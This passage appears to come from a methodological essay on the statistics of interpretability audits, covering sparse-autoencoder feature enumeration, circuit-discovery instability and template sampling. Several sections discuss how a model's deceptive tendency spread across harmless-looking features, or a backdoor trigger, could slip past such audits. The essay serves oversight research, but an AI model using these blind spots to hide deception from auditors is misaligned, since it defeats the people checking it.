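An auditor who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate as a precaution will be too quick to dismiss a feature that the screen flags. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the rule of three when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave about 5%.

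### Enumerative safety

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls the hope of checking every feature "enumerative safety" and credits it to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition. The paper describes an "ambitious dream" of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive.

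The 2022 proposal addresses claims like "this model will never deceive", which cover every possible input and so can't be tested exhaustively. A complete list of features would be finite, so one could make claims about everything on it. The proposal assumes that any model of the world will represent bad behaviour, so it suggests subtler claims than the absence of a deception feature, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Olah, who returned to the idea in 2023, calls it vague and highly speculative.

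A census would remove the sampling error, but it would still depend on the assumption that a dangerous property has a feature to find. There are several ways for that to be false:

- The autoencoder may split the property. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a "scientist" feature that becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Splitting makes it more likely that a sample includes some piece of the property, but each piece may look harmless.
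- More specific features may absorb part of it, so that a general feature for deception stays silent on exactly the cases that another feature has taken over.
- It may exist only as a pattern across many features. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) cites work by Bhalla and colleagues on structure that is spread over groups of features in this way.
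- It may lie in the reconstruction error, which has no features to rate.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further and suggests that a network may have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess-playing network could use a collection of circuits and heuristics to apply the rule for how knights move, with no feature that stands for the rule. Some features may also make sense only inside a computation, like the counter in a program's loop. A rater who sees only passages would probably find them meaningless.

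A larger dictionary does not necessarily come closer to a complete list of the model's features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features are enough to describe them, but a large autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination.

The essay offers more arguments than experiments, and its author accepts that many concepts do have their own directions. That is enough for an audit that reports an average, because a few exceptions hardly change the result, but a single exception can invalidate a guarantee. If a model's tendency to deceive comes from many features that are each harmless, a perfect rater could correctly report that none of the 20,000 features is dangerous and still miss that tendency.

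### Guarantees without a complete list

Greenspan and colleagues propose a different route to worst-case guarantees, using renormalisation. Physicists use it to describe a system at a coarse scale without tracking every particle. They average out fine detail step by step and identify which details still matter at the larger scale. Applied to a network, renormalisation would give a coarse description and a bound on how much the discarded detail could change the result.

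Such a bound would suit the existence question much better than a sample. Auditors would not have to find every rare feature if they could show that whatever they left out was too weak to matter.

So far this is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they say the right notion of scale has yet to be discovered. They also allow that the result may be diagnostics instead of guarantees. The hardest case would probably be a backdoor, where a short trigger phrase switches the model to different behaviour. Backdoors are designed so that a fine detail has a large effect, so anyone using a method that averages out fine detail would have to prove that no such trigger exists.

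## Auditing circuits by sampling prompts and templates

Auditors can draw features from a list, but a claim about a circuit covers every prompt that poses a certain task. One much-studied task, indirect object identification, is to complete "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna". A template is a sentence like this with gaps for the names, place and object, and a prompt is a template with the gaps filled. To find out how well a circuit accounts for the task, auditors have to sample templates, and then prompts from each. To make a claim about the whole model, they would also have to sample tasks.

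The circuit is itself an estimate. Researchers usually pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which a changed name removes the clue to the answer. They run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the activation along one edge (a connection between two components) with its value from the corrupted prompt. The edge's effect on that prompt is the resulting change in how strongly the output favors the right answer. Researchers average these effects over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages, so a different set of prompts could produce a different circuit.

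An edge's contribution to a circuit depends on which other edges are present, so edges are not independent draws and $s/\sqrt{n}$ over edges is not a valid standard error. If two routes through the model do the same job, a method that removes edges one at a time may drop one route and then have to keep the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for a copying task under five conditions. The edges common to all five recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model, and the edges found under just one condition recovered none on their own.

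### From variable effects to unstable circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from two tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of an edge's average effect. Exact computation needs separate runs for every edge, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates all the effects at once from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average effect.

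Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With 100 independent prompts, the relative standard error of an edge's average effect is 5% if the standard deviation is half the average, and 10% if it equals the average. Applying the cut-off undoes some of this benefit, because a small change in the average can move a borderline edge into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits of equal size, an index of .8 means that they share 89% of their edges, and .56 means 72%. In three experiments, they varied the data by bootstrap resampling, by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing the prompts. The published averages cover different cases because one task had no paraphrases, so the last column uses only the five combinations of model and task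 that all three experiments include.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index, as published | Same five cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap resampling | .56 | .43 |
| New datasets | .79 | .75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | .80 | .80 |

The gap between the top two rows is odd, since a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. For Llama 3.2 1B on indirect objects, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on 15% with new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling, so the bootstrap figures don't isolate sampling noise.

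Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds .8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight model-task combinations passed: GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which produced the same circuit every time. That pass looks doubtful because the published divergence between circuit and model is exactly zero, although the two disagree on 8% of prompts.

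The threshold is also strict for small circuits. If one edge in a seven-edge circuit is replaced by another, the index is 6/8, or .75. The indirect-object circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges.

How often each edge appears is more informative. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small while also varying the discovery method's settings. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared at least once, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a few appeared in more than 80%. An auditor could publish these frequencies instead of a single circuit diagram.

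### A steadier way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think that part of the noise comes from a flaw in the standard approximation. EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and computes the gradient $g_k$ of the output at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation $a$. The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

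$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

The difference matters when an activation changes mostly where it has no effect on the output. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample, the output is the sum of two branches. The first changes the output by 2/3 and the second by 1. The activation in the first branch changes by 5/3, but its gradient is zero in the middle third of the path, where it changes fastest. Its average gradient is 2/3, so EAP-IG scores it 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and ranks it above the second branch, which scores 1. With small enough steps, CEAP gives the correct scores of 2/3 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact version of their score always ranks such additive branches correctly.

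Researchers tested CEAP against EAP-IG on four models and three tasks. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of roughly 10,000, found a circuit for each subset, and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and finding them took similar compute. They were not consistently more faithful, so CEAP's advantage is in repeatability.

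A circuit's faithfulness also varies from prompt to prompt, and Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is mostly harmless. They measure how far the ratio of the circuit's effect to the model's effect is from 1. This distance reached 20 on one prompt but was small on most prompts from the same template. Large distances usually occur because the model's effect, the ratio's denominator, is tiny. To use invented numbers, if the circuit's effect differs from the model's by .02, the distance is .05 when the model's effect is .4 and 20 when it is .001. In their data, prompts with small model effects tended to have large relative errors but small absolute ones.

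They therefore recommend dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total effect, instead of averaging the per-prompt ratios. This prevents one prompt from dominating the score, but it lets errors cancel. A circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and undershoots on the other half could score a perfect 1, so auditors should also report the average absolute error.

### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

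The circuit found for a task can depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every way of phrasing it. Training models with mostly zero weights makes circuits smaller, but it did not give the templates a shared circuit.

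Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that traces a circuit from one run of the model. They used indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, while Pythia-160M's split by wording.

Franco and colleagues also looked at the signals that components pass to one another. When the right name comes second, several attention heads in GPT-2 mark it as the second item of a pair, and a later head uses this mark to copy the name. When it comes first, the mark doesn't help, and the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The difference in how the model solves the task seems real, but a language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and the researchers call those descriptions suggestive.

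Bayat Makou and colleagues argue the opposite, that circuits can look different and compute the same thing. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence of words that appeared earlier and has to repeat the word that followed it. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three draws per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, the Jaccard index averaged .385 for pairs of circuits from the same band and .366 for pairs from different bands, so most of the difference between circuits was present even within a band.

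They then added the edges specific to one band to the common core and tested the resulting circuit on every band. The added edges improved performance on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. The same procedure found specialization in small models that had learned two different rules, so the test can detect it. The circuits are not quite interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were right on 72% of prompts with rare words, while circuits found on rare words were right on 92% of prompts with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

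These results show that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of a different mechanism. They don't refute the work on templates, because the copying prompts all had the same structure. Showing that different templates use different mechanisms would require running each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts.

Wu and colleagues tested a circuit from one template on a subject-verb prompt from another. The full model gave the correct verb a probability .12 higher than the incorrect one. The difference was .07 with the prompt's own circuit and −.22 with the borrowed circuit, which they interpret as a push in the wrong direction. But everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also give a negative difference. Without the score for the corrupted prompt, we can't rule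 out that the borrowed circuit simply failed to help.

Auditors can separate the explanations as they would for scores from different corpora, by finding circuits from two independent sets of prompts for each template. They can then run every circuit on every template to see whether any extra disagreement between templates affects performance. These runs should keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

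Whether variation counts as error depends on the claim. Finding another set of edges that does equally well casts doubt on the claim that the model uses exactly these edges, but not on the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's answers. A difference between templates can be both a fact about the model and a source of sampling error. Someone who tests five templates and makes a claim about the task in general is treating templates as a random facet, and another five could have given a different average.

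### How many templates and how many prompts

Suppose auditors want to know how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model. They draw $T$ templates and $n$ prompts from each. If $\sigma^2_T$ is the variance of the true averages between templates and $\sigma^2_p$ the variance between prompts within a template, the variance of the overall average is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{T\,n}$$

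More prompts per template reduce only the second term. Templates usually cost more, because someone has to write each one, construct its corrupted version and check that the model can do the task. With a cost of $c_T$ per template and $c_p$ per prompt, a budget $K$ buys $T = K/(c_T + c_p n)$ templates. Substituting this gives

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2_T c_T + \sigma^2_p c_p + \sigma^2_T c_p\, n + \frac{\sigma^2_p c_T}{n}\right)$$

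Only the last two terms depend on $n$, and their product is constant. Their sum is therefore smallest when they are equal, the same argument as for features and raters, and

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_T\,\sigma^2_p}{c_p\,\sigma^2_T}}$$

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. A richer auditor should buy more templates and keep the number of prompts per template the same.

For an invented case, let $\sigma^2_T$ be .02 and $\sigma^2_p$ be .08, which would fit a circuit that matches the model on about 89% of prompts. If a template costs 10 and a prompt costs 1, the best $n$ is √40, or about 6. With a budget of 320:

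| Templates × prompts each | Total prompts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 × 1 | 29 | .059 |
| 20 × 6 | 120 | .041 |
| 14 × 12 | 168 | .044 |
| 10 × 22 | 220 | .049 |
| 5 × 54 | 270 | .066 |

The design with five templates has more than twice as many prompts as the best design but a much larger error. Even unlimited prompts from those five templates would leave a standard error of .063. Auditors who pooled the 270 prompts and applied $s/\sqrt{n}$ would report a standard error of about .019, although those prompts have an effective sample size of only 23.

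Rough estimates of the variance components are enough here too. If the estimate of $\sigma^2_T$ is four times too large or too small, the auditors will use about 3 or 12 prompts per template instead of 6, and the standard error will rise by less than 10%. They then calculate the final standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the template averages by $\sqrt{T}$, as with the raters' averages in the nested design. A 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate with five templates, and 2.1 with twenty.

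No list of all possible templates exists, so the auditors need a rule for producing them, such as taking sentences that pose the task from a named corpus. Their result then applies to the templates the rule could have produced. If one person invents all twenty templates, the templates may reflect that person's habits, and the auditors can't detect this from the formula.

The formula also assumes a fixed circuit. The auditors should find the circuit on one random set of templates and test it on another, because a circuit usually does better on the prompts used to find it. To make a claim about what a discovery method typically finds, they also need to repeat the discovery. The variance between the resulting circuits then has the same role as the variance between training runs did for dictionaries. Repeated discovery can take a lot of compute, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736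 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits. They also found that keeping the edges selected in most draws raised accuracy by about 5 points, so repeated runs can improve the circuit as well as measure its stability.

### Circuits that researchers chose to show

Some circuits consist of autoencoder features, and it is tempting to use the ratings of those features as a sample of the dictionary. In 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits* compared human ratings of random features with ratings of the 30 features that had the largest effects on each of two tasks. One task was subject-verb agreement, and the other was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. The ratings run from 0 to 100:

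| How the units were chosen | Features | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effects, verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effects, professions | 81.5 | 36.0 |

An auditor who rated only the profession features would overstate the dictionary's average by 29 points. Many features in that circuit detect gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognize. The 9.5-point gap for verb agreement is less certain, because with 30 features it could be partly due to chance. Selection made little difference for neurons, so a large effect does not by itself make a unit easier to explain.

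Rating several circuits doesn't necessarily help, because they may share most of their features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, two of the agreement circuits for sentences with different structures shared more than 85% of their features. If the 30 features rated from each circuit overlapped as much, the 60 ratings would cover only about 35 different features.

Researchers also tend to select circuits that are small enough to describe. For its case study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* set a high threshold so that people could annotate every node. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

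The choice of prompts can introduce a similar bias. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* discovered thousands of behaviours automatically, starting from text on which the model predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence. Both choices make sense for studying how a model succeeds. But a list of tasks built this way would leave out whatever the model does poorly, so a whole-model audit that sampled from it would probably be too optimistic.

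Published studies rarely report how many attempts failed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic, plans rhymes and answers multi-step questions, and reports that its method gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts tried, a rate that readers could not infer from the case studies alone. The paper describes the published cases as successes and a biased sample, and adds that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

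That figure does not estimate the success rate in the model's ordinary use, because Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts themselves and did not define "satisfying" in advance. An audit could instead draw prompts at random from a stated source, fix the criterion before tracing any of them, and count every attempt. With 60 independent prompts and a success rate of 25%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

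The cause of some failures will be unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or it may have planned words that their replacement model had no features for. An audit of how much researchers can explain should count all the poems as attempts and report the unresolved ones separately, since dropping them would raise the success rate even though researchers had explained no more poems.
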